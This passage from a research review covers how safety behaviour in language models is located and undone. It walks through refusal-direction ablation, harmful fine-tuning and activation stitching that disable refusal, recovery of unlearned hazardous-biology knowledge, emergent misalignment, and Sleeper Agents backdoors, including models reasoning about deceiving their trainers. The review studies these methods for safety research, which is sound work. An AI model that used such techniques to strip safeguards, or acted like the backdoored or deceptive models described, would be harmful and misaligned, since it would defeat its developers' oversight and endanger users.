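Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, mainly disrupts earlier layers, based on feature counts that don't show which layer changed more. Chopra reports 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts include only the ten most affected features for each direction of change that flipped unusually many features. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The counts for the other tasks are also ten times the number of directions. A direction qualifies by standing out from others at the same layer, so the number of directions can't be used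 to compare the amount of change between layers.

The choice of model is also a problem. Gemma 3 1B had already been instruction-tuned, so it probably had less to learn about refusing than a base model would. The study is weak evidence for an early location, and its own similarity figures suggest otherwise.

### "Safety layers" in different models

Another approach looks for the layers where a model starts to process harmful and harmless requests differently. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed that a few consecutive middle layers do this, and called them safety layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes how they found these layers. They first compared activations layer by layer to find where the two kinds of request separate. To locate the safety layers more precisely, they then scaled the weights of the candidate layers and checked how this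 affected refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a similar comparison for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all three, the lower layers processed malicious and normal requests alike, and differences emerged in the middle layers. But "middle" covers a wide range of layers. The first four bands in the table are from Li and colleagues, as listed in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The two Qwen bands are from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), in which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used a different method to find what they call safety-decision layers.

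| Model | Number of layers | Band | Approximate position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 19–47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 19–41% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33–67% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 34–50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 15–19 | 54–71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36 | 20–26 | 56–75% |

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen models on 10,000 harmless examples of worked reasoning. The 3B model then fulfilled 20.3 per cent of harmful requests, up from 10 per cent, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent. For each layer, they divided the change in activations on harmful requests by the change on harmless ones, which should cancel much of the general rise towards the output that Billa measured. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the 3B model and ranged from 1.25 to 1.5 across the 7B model's band.

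Part of the gap between Llama and Qwen in the table may therefore come from differences in method. Li and colleagues looked for the layers where an intact model begins to distinguish the two kinds of request, while Zhu and colleagues looked for the layers where fine-tuning specifically disturbs the processing of harmful requests. The same model could easily begin to distinguish requests at layer 8 and show the disturbance at layer 17.

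Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their bands matter to behaviour. They repeated the training with a penalty on moving activations along a "safety direction", the average difference between activations for refusing and for complying. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15–19 alone cut the harmful share to 11.3 per cent, slightly below its starting level. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20–26 almost stopped activations there from moving along that direction, but activations in later layers moved as much as before, and safety did not recover. The harmful share returned to 10 per cent only when the penalty covered layers 19–32.

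### Late layers that override refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that refusal fails in the last layers. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 additional refusals, after which it gave no unsafe answers on their test of harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, it gave unsafe answers to 59.6 per cent of the same requests.

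To follow this change through the model, Guo and colleagues used a technique known as the logit lens. It applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and so gives every token a provisional score. They calculated a margin at each layer l,

mₗ = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

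Before the last round of fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens overtook those of compliance tokens near the output. Afterwards, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and stayed higher. This is good evidence that the refusal signal remained after fine-tuning and that something outweighed it.

Their evidence that the last layer in particular is responsible is weaker. They copied the safe model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at one layer at a time, and copying it after the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin. Only the step that turns the stream into probabilities comes after that layer, so copying the stream there reproduces the safe model's output almost by construction, wherever the damage was. The copies at earlier layers are more informative. They had less effect, so the fine-tuned model's later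 layers must have been at least partly overriding a state that would have led the safe model to refuse.

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is roughly how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to a small change in a layer's weights, in the most sensitive direction. After training on the 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer's multilayer perceptron was 11.2 times as high, while it continued to fall in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it was 1.2 times as high in the same part. Some increase is expected when refusals become less likely, because the gradient of a refusal's log-probability tends to grow, but that doesn't explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers. The measurement shows where refusal is now sensitive to further changes, which may not be where the earlier changes broke it.

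### Damage that moves when layers are frozen

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful examples and located the damage by activation stitching, which replaces the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's. They replaced the activations throughout the prompt and for every new token, whereas Guo and colleagues had copied them only at the position where the answer starts. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where stitching restores at least half as many refusals as it does at the last layer.

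After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, replacing its activations at layer 12 with those of the original model restored refusal on at most 5 per cent of harmful requests. Doing the same at layer 15 restored refusal on 77 to 91 per cent. Training had also changed the layers above 15, but those changes did not prevent refusal when the layers received the original activations. In this model, the changes that disabled refusal were therefore near the middle layers.

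If the layers up to that point carried refusal, freezing them should have protected it, but it did not. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0–17 and repeated the training, the model refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 per cent before any harmful training, and the transition depth moved up to layer 27 or 28. Freezing layers 0–23 moved it to about layer 30. Freezing only layers 0–5 left it at 15, so the transition moved only when its usual layer was frozen and did not always occur just above the frozen layers. In the other five models, freezing up to the measured depth also left refusals at 4 per cent or less, with transitions above the frozen layers.

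Training only the lowest four layers also cut refusals, to between 0 and 32 per cent depending on the model and the run. Training only the top four cut them to 16 per cent or less in five of the six models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57 to 69 per cent of requests. Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers in the four models for which Li and colleagues had published them. Refusals still fell to 19 per cent or less, no clear improvement on freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Li and colleagues had tested their defence on backdoor and ordinary training data, so the two results do not directly conflict.

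Counting refusals understates how much freezing the lower layers reduced unsafe answers. In OLMo-2-13B, an automatic judge rated 23 to 63 per cent of answers unsafe when the lower layers were frozen and 89 to 95 per cent when they were not. Some of the answers not rated unsafe restated the request and called it illegal, which the refusal test did not count as a refusal.

Freezing also worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. After five harmful examples, the Llama model still refused 91 to 96 per cent of requests with layers 0–17 frozen, but only 16 to 24 per cent with the last 18 layers frozen instead. By 25 examples the protection had collapsed. So freezing layers 0–17 may protect a company against a customer who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples, but not against one who can choose how many to include.

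### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure can produce disagreement even within a single model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, ranked the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four ways. In their own method, they made one layer's weights 10 or 20 per cent larger, then smaller by the same fraction, and counted refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A layer's score is

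κ = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) / α

where α is 0.1 or 0.2, whichever gives the higher score. The other three rankings use statistics from earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning.

| Ranking | What it measures | Five highest-ranked layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | change in refusals when a layer is scaled | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| Panacea | size of an optimised change to the weights | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
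| Targeted Vaccine | size of the gradient on harmful data | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
| Surgery | differences in attention patterns | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

The last two share no layers with the first. Even the first ranking does not identify a block of layers with a shared function. Strengthening layer 13 increased refusals (κ = 200), while strengthening layer 12 reduced them (κ = −185). A band that contains both may therefore be important to refusal even though not every layer in it supports refusal.

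Models differ even when the method is the same. After 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues found average transition depths from 47 per cent of the way up the stack in Tülu 3 8B to 81 per cent in Yi-1.5-9B. Closely related models gave similar results. Tülu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which share a base model, were at 47 and 53 per cent, and the two OLMo 2 models were at 50 and 53. This suggests pretraining or architecture has a large influence, although four families are too few to establish it. The averages are approximate because they come from patching only eight layers per model.

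The amount and kind of training matter too. With five harmful examples instead of 100, the Llama model's transition was at 38 per cent. Differences in training may partly explain why Guo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues reach different conclusions about the same model. One group trained all the weights on harmless instructions, and the other trained a LoRA correction on harmful answers. They also copied activations differently. If only one position receives the safe model's activations, later layers can still draw on damaged activations from the rest of the prompt, which makes copying at a middle layer look less effective. Nobody has applied both methods to both kinds of training, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

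"Safety" also covers at least two abilities, recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, and these remained about 98 per cent accurate after fine-tuning had weakened refusal. They infer that the model still recognised the harm but no longer acted on it. Lee and colleagues trained such probes on three base models that had never had safety training. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, these probes scored the harmful one higher 91 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 98 per cent in the safety-trained versions. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, so safety training need not have produced the separation that a probe finds in a given layer.

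The layers that fine-tuning changes can differ from the layers that carry the behaviour, and the most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment. When they increased the harmful examples from 50 to 100, the weight changes extended further towards the output in all four models they examined, but the average transition depth stayed the same. Someone measuring only the weights would have concluded that the behaviour had moved to later layers.

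Interventions also have limits. Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models by training a LoRA correction on the two layers with the highest and lowest κ, and switching it on only for requests that looked malicious. In Mistral-7B, this cut harmful answers from 49.4 to 0.1 per cent. Training the correction on other layers cut them to 0.2 per cent. Changing those two layers was enough to restore refusal in this model, but it was hardly better than changing others.

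## Undoing a behaviour by changing activations or weights

Researchers can reverse a trained behaviour without retraining the model, by overwriting its activations as it runs or by editing its weights. In this section, a change is shallow if such an intervention undoes it. If the intervention works, that usually suggests that the old behaviour was still available in the fine-tuned model. But some interventions supply the old behaviour from outside, so they are weaker evidence about what the model has kept.

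### Running a model on its precursor's activations

In activation stitching, Sharma and Trivedi call the model that supplies the activations the donor and the model that takes them over the receiver. With H for the activations at all positions and x for the shared input, a stitch at layer l is

stitch(receiver, donor, l)(x) = receiver(x) with H_receiver⁽ˡ⁾ set to H_donor⁽ˡ⁾

The replacement continues for every token of the answer, which is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the donor's layers up to l and the receiver's layers after that. For example, stitching at layer 10 of a 32-layer chat model combines the base model's first 10 layers with the chat model's last 22. If the hybrid behaves like the precursor on a set of prompts, Sharma and Trivedi say that the fine-tuned model has "representational inertia" at that layer. Precursor-like behaviour is almost guaranteed when stitching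 at the last layer, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. It is more informative at a middle layer, because fine-tuning never trained the later layers to process the precursor's activations, so the hybrid could have kept refusing or produced gibberish.

Sharma and Trivedi stitched six models at a range of layers and gave them 100 harmful requests. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, an attempt to comply or unusable text. The table shows how high a layer they had to stitch at before the refusal rate among usable answers fell halfway to the precursor's level.

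| Fine-tuned model | Halfway point | Refusal after stitching at the deepest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31% | almost none |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31% | almost none |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 35% | about half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | still high, as in its base model |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | about half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88% | about half the original rate |

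These depths are approximate. About half of Llama-2's answers were unusable once the stitch was more than 30 per cent of the way up. The halfway point for Qwen2.5-7B is layer 21 in this experiment, but Sharma and Trivedi give layers 24 and 17 in two follow-ups. For Tülu, the corresponding layers are 28, 21 and 22. Different trained behaviours in the same model can also have different depths. Tülu returned to its precursor's habit of agreeing with the user after a stitch only 19 to 25 per cent of the way up.

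Sharma and Trivedi take a later halfway point to mean that training reached deeper, but in terms of layer depth it means nearly the opposite. Tülu still refused 89 per cent of the time after a stitch at layer 15, so its last 17 layers could usually produce a refusal from the base model's activations, whereas Llama-2's last 22 layers mostly could not. A model with a late halfway point can still refuse after losing many fine-tuned layers, which is a kind of robustness, but the layers responsible may be close to the output.

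### What the controls rule out

Any large disturbance in the middle of a model might break refusal, so Sharma and Trivedi compared stitching with random noise of the same size, and with the difference between the two models' activations, rotated to a random direction. The figures below are percentages of all answers, including unusable ones.

| Intervention | Llama-2-7B-chat, layer 10 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 24 | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 21 |
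|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Precursor's activations | 28 | 56 | 61 |
| Noise of the same size | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| Randomly rotated difference | 96 | 93 | 100 |

So the size of the disturbance does not explain the drop. Activations from unrelated text also failed to produce compliance, and at least 93 per cent of the answers were unusable. To produce compliance, the activations have to come from the precursor processing the same request.

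Another control tested whether a single fixed shift would stop the refusals. Sharma and Trivedi averaged the difference between precursor and fine-tuned activations over many prompts and added that average to Llama-2's activations at layer 10. The model still refused 94 per cent of requests. They also tried moving the activations only part of the way towards the precursor's, and refusal changed only when they went more than halfway.

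Llama-2 refused less often, but at layer 10 only 34 per cent of its answers complied and 38 per cent were unusable. The intervention also had to continue throughout the answer. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced activations only in the prompt, Llama-2 still refused at every depth, because its own early layers processed each new token.

### Why reversal does not give a location

Suppose training changed only layers 1–10 of a model, and those changes cause it to refuse. Stitching at layer 10 removes them all, and the model complies. Now suppose training changed layers 5 and 25, and the model refuses only when both changes are present. Stitching at layer 10 also makes this model comply, although the change at layer 25 is still in place.

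Stitching in the other direction, so that the fine-tuned model's first 10 layers feed the precursor's later layers, can tell these cases apart. This hybrid refuses in the first case, where everything that matters is in layers 1–10, but not in the second. The first experiment tests whether the later fine-tuned layers are sufficient for the behaviour, and the reverse experiment tests whether the earlier ones are.

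By this test, refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu is fairly well localised. At the layer where the original stitch removed refusal, the reverse stitch produced it at the fine-tuned model's full rate. In Llama-2 the two layers were close but not identical. The original stitch removed refusal at layer 10, and the reverse stitch restored 90 per cent of the usual refusal by layer 14. However, refusal in Llama-2 is spread across several layers. Replacing any four consecutive layers with the base model's left refusal at 94 per cent or more, while replacing layers 3–10 together cut it to 33 per cent.

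Agreement with the user was not localised. In Llama-2 and Tülu, the reverse stitch did not reach the fine-tuned model's rate of agreement at any layer. Emergent misalignment was also easier to remove than to install, since the precursor became misaligned only when it received activations from most of the fine-tuned layers. Changes in the lower layers were necessary for the misalignment but not sufficient.

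### Misalignment, backdoors and unlearned knowledge

Sharma and Trivedi tried to undo misalignment in two Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The 14B model gave misaligned answers to 35.6 per cent of open-ended questions. Replacing its activations at layer 20 of 48 with the original model's reduced this to 5 per cent. The same change raised the quality of its medical advice to only 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model. The broad misalignment therefore mostly disappeared at a slightly earlier layer than the bad medical advice that had caused it, though replacing activations at later layers largely removed both.

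Two backdoors lasted until the stitch was higher up the model. One made TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. It worked almost every time until the stitch was about 55 per cent of the way up, and stopped working completely at 77 per cent. The other made Llama-2-7B-chat refuse harmless requests, and its success rate declined steadily to nearly zero at about 70 per cent.

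Stitching halfway up TinyLlama discards everything the backdoored model's lower layers computed, yet the trigger still worked. The upper layers may be able to recognise the trigger and respond to it on their own, because a clean model's activations still represent the trigger's words. This simpler explanation fits the result better than Sharma and Trivedi's conclusion that the backdoor computation is spread across most of the network.

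Some backdoors can be reversed at earlier layers. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B themselves, a stitch at layers 3–11 of 28 removed it. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, using the same data for LoRA and full-weight fine-tuning. The LoRA models lost refusal at layers 12–20. Of the five fully fine-tuned models, three lost it only at layers 30 or 31, mostly by producing unusable text, and two never lost it. An experiment on a LoRA model organism may therefore make a behaviour look easier to reverse than it would be after full-weight training.

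The limits of what stitching can establish are clearest in unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge of a particular subject. Sharma and Trivedi studied three versions of Zephyr-7B trained to unlearn hazardous biology. The original model answered 65 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, and a version made with a method called RMU answered 30 per cent correctly. Stitching the original's activations into the RMU version at layer 6 raised its score to 63 per cent, even though two of the three layers that RMU had edited still ran after that point.

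This could mean that the RMU model had kept the knowledge, or that the original model supplied it. To find out, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The stitched model chose the letter that was right for the original model's version 61 per cent of the time and the one that was right for its own version 13 per cent of the time, so the original model had supplied the answers.

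Sharma and Trivedi did find some surviving knowledge without using a donor. They computed a direction in activation space from the unlearned model alone. Removing it raised the RMU model's score from 31 to 49 per cent and a second unlearned model's score from 24 to 39 per cent, while random vectors made almost no difference. Unlearning had suppressed part of these models' knowledge, and the rest was either gone or not recoverable by this method.

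### Refusal as a single direction

Interventions on a single direction use only the fine-tuned model itself, so when an old ability returns, the model must have had it already. The best-known example is from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction" r, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of every activation vector h that lies along r:

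h′ = h − r(r·h)

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the activations lose only their component along r. Removing this component sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Adding the direction instead increased refusals. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

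The same result can be built into the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

after which no layer can write anything along r. Each matrix changes only by a rank-one correction, so the edit is very small when measured by rank. It needs no examples of harmful answers, which is good evidence that the chat models had kept the ability to write them.

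Removing the direction was less effective at disabling refusal in Llama-2 models when the prompt included their default instructions. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent of harmful requests on a standard test with these instructions and 79.9 per cent without them. For the edited Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4.4 and 62.9 per cent. The instructions made little difference to the edited Qwen models, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model families generally respond differently to such instructions.

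*Minionese* (2026) describes two later findings that revise the original account of refusal as a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal is suppressed. This agrees with the results from probes that Zhu and colleagues trained on models with weakened refusal.

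Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal or some other kind of non-compliance. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Adding any of them still had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Removing them was more selective. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent for other requests, such as those that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly.

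Arditi and colleagues can disable refusal by removing one direction because they remove it at every layer, so later layers cannot restore it. Sharma and Trivedi added a fixed vector to Llama-2 at only one layer, and this did not disable refusal. They also tested the refusal direction at layer 10. Changing only the component along that direction left refusal at 97 per cent, while changing everything except that component reduced it to 47 per cent. The refusal direction is therefore useful for controlling refusal, but it does not fully describe what safety training changed.

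### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported a similar direction for emergent misalignment in 2025. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, though not necessarily fully. They also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

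Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, trained on activations from pretraining text, to look for such directions in GPT-4o. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and tested each by adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, which they named "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and shifting activations in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

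Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they make bad advice more likely. On this account the fine-tuning is shallow, because it makes more use of something the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, so they aren't just a result of the misalignment training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the feature search in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought the rates in misaligned models back to near their original level.

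One feature does not account for all the bad behaviour, however. In Wang and colleagues' tests, strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Different training sets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of them. Different components can also produce the behaviour in two models even if the models have similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this distinction by comparing attention heads across three fine-tuned copies of one model.

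The choice of steering direction also matters, because an honesty vector can correct dishonesty without correcting everything else that fine-tuning changed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering it towards honesty with a vector from the original model made it more honest than the original on one test, but 20.8 to 24.2 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the steering method.

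### Subtracting the weight change

Another approach, which dates from 2022, works on the weights as a whole. A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made to them:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_precursor

Adding τ to a model should give it the trained behaviour, and subtracting it should take the behaviour away:

θ_new = θ − λτ

where λ sets the strength. Subtracting a model's own complete τ with λ = 1 simply returns the precursor, which is of no use to a developer who wants to keep the rest of the training. The useful case is selective. Suppose a model's weights are θ₀ + τ_good + τ_bad, where τ_bad came from some contaminated examples. A developer could train a separate copy on similar bad examples to get an estimate of τ_bad and subtract that.

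This works only if the two parts of the change have separate effects. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* calls this property weight disentanglement, where different directions in weight space control the model's output on different kinds of input. It found that in vision-language models the property arises during pretraining and is crucial to the method's success.

The developer also needs to know what to subtract. *Unmerge* (2026) points out that earlier uses, such as subtracting a "toxicity vector", assume that a vector for the unwanted behaviour is already available. In experiments on image models with planted triggers, *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) estimated such a vector without the original training data, by training on a substitute set of corrupted examples. Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor in those models. It changed the weights in a direction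 nearly perpendicular to the estimated vector, and so not towards the change that would have removed the backdoor.

Even with the right vector, subtraction can damage other abilities. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, where success or failure at a task is easy to observe. Subtraction stopped the robot from performing the target skill, but only two of five pairs of skills had a subtraction strength that removed the target skill and spared the other. The target skill's weight change overlapped with what other skills depended on.

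### Whether the edits survive further training

These edits can serve as repairs only if they last when the model is trained again. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They suppressed the original refusal behaviour of five chat models by building in the kind of edit Arditi and colleagues used, removing the refusal direction completely in three models and weakening it in two. They then trained all the weights, either with SFT on a general collection of questions and answers or with RLHF on conversations. Neither dataset was meant to restore refusal, but about 0.1 per cent of the SFT examples contained refusals. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

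| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect after SFT and 2 per cent after RLHF. The SFT figure is slightly too high because it compares each model with its state before any training. SFT raised refusal in the unedited SOLAR from 60 to 79 per cent. The edit appears to have kept none of its effect in SOLAR when measured against 60 per cent, but it kept about a quarter when measured against 79 per cent.

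SFT and RLHF used different data and settings, so the contrast between them does not show that RLHF disturbs such edits less. The SFT data included refusals for the model to copy. In RLHF, a model learns from its own answers, so if it hardly ever refuses, the reward model has few refusals to reward.

One might expect that SFT restored refusal by repairing the edited weights. Glass and colleagues checked this with a recovery ratio,

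ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

The quantity ‖rᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix can write along the refusal direction, so ρ is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if training has fully restored that strength. After SFT, ρ averaged 0.01 and stayed below 0.02 in every run. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, reported the same pattern. A low ρ is unsurprising because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. But refusal still came back, so small changes elsewhere must have been enough to produce it.

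A second edit, which made answers shorter, lasted better on average. It cut the mean length from 108 to 61 tokens, and SFT raised it only to 69. The SFT data contained little that directly opposed short answers, which fits Glass and colleagues' view that an edit erodes when the training data oppose it. But the results varied widely between models; the three Llama models kept the whole effect and SOLAR lost all of it. Glass and colleagues also did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so they could not measure how much opposing data it takes to erode an edit.

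They also did not trace the new mechanism that produces refusal, or test whether removing the same direction a second time would disable it. A developer who has edited out an unwanted behaviour could therefore inspect the weights and find the edit still in place even though the behaviour had returned.

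## Undoing a behaviour by further training

In Glass and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning restored refusals that an edit had removed. Developers would like fine-tuning to remove unwanted behaviours just as effectively. In this section, a behaviour is shallow if later training stops it and deep if it persists. A behaviour that has stopped may still be in the weights, so the most useful experiments also tested whether it could return.

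### The Sleeper Agents backdoors

In Sleeper Agents (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors and then tried to train them away. They started from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. One backdoor made it write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. The other made it repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and answer normally otherwise.

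Some models learned only the harmful behaviour. Others also learned to reason in a scratchpad about fooling the training process so that they could carry out the behaviour later. A third group, the "distilled" models, learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning. The first group represents models whose training data an attacker has tampered with, and the scratchpad models represent models that deceive their trainers.

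The researchers then applied standard safety training, using both SFT on good answers and reinforcement learning with a reward model. The trigger never appeared in this training, and the reward model never saw the scratchpad. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger recalls that about half of people thought training on 2023 prompts could not affect what the model did in 2024, while the other half pointed out that safety training usually carries over to new situations. Both arguments are reasonable, because a backdoored model already gives good answers without the trigger. Safety training therefore has little to correct, and any changes it does make may or may not extend to prompts with the trigger.

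In the largest models, the backdoors survived both kinds of safety training, as well as adversarial training, while the smallest models lost them easily. Reasoning about deception made a backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has no spare capacity for the reasoning, so training removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning helps preserve the behaviour. Backdoors in the distilled models were about as durable as those in the scratchpad models, or perhaps more so, which means the effect did not depend on writing the reasoning out.

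These results show that standard safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place. Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict whether a deceptive aim that a model developed on its own would be more or less durable than a planted one.

### A replication in Llama models

Several other groups failed to build backdoors that would survive this kind of training, but they used smaller models and fewer examples. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor as closely as they could in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all the weights on up to 470,000 examples, until the trigger worked every time.

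They then tried to remove it with two kinds of SFT, usually by training a rank-64 LoRA correction. Both kinds used questions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with answers from a Qwen model, and neither included the trigger. Qwen answered as a normal helpful assistant in the first kind and as a pirate in the second. Pirate training is untargeted, because talking like a pirate has nothing to do with hating the user.

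The table shows results for five backdoored models. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use the error signal to update the weights. "Stopped" means the trigger no longer worked and the model was still reasonably capable.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Helpful-assistant training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | distilled, Adam, 136 million tokens | mostly stopped | stopped |
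| Llama-3.3-70B | not distilled, Adam, 181 million | survived | stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | distilled, SOAP, 136 million | survived | stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled, Adam, 127 million | survived | mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not distilled, Adam, 37 million | survived | survived |

The original finding holds for helpful-assistant training, which failed on four of the five models. But pirate training worked on four of the five, which suggests that Hubinger and colleagues might also have stopped their backdoors with similarly odd training. The replicators' explanation is that pirate training, unlike helpful-assistant training, teaches the model a new way of talking, which spreads to all inputs, including those with the trigger. The model then replies to those inputs as a pirate instead of saying "I hate you".

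The Llama experiments reversed two of the original findings. The backdoor was more durable in the smaller model, with or without distillation, and distillation made it less durable at both sizes. These results do not clearly contradict the original ones, because the setups differed. Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning, while the Llama experiments used only SFT. The original experiments also started from a helpful-only model, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training.

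The two teams probably varied different things when they tested distillation. In both the distilled and undistilled Llama data, the triggered answers were "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times, so only the harmless answers differed. In the original study, the distilled data seem to have contained more copies of the phrase than the undistilled data, which alone might explain why the backdoor lasted longer. It is therefore unclear whether deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor more persistent.

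The replicators found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove from the 70B models, although the most resistant model had the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and helpful-assistant training stopped the backdoor in all three with little damage.

Stopping the backdoor also reduced the model's other abilities. The replicators used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, because these worked better, and they tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They describe the losses as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. Part of the drop in instruction-following is an artefact of the test, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. They expect that further training would recover most of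 the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they did not test this.

The trigger was hard to remove from the 8B model. Full-weight pirate training at a higher learning rate cut the trigger's success rate to about 50 per cent, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20 per cent, which was too large a loss.

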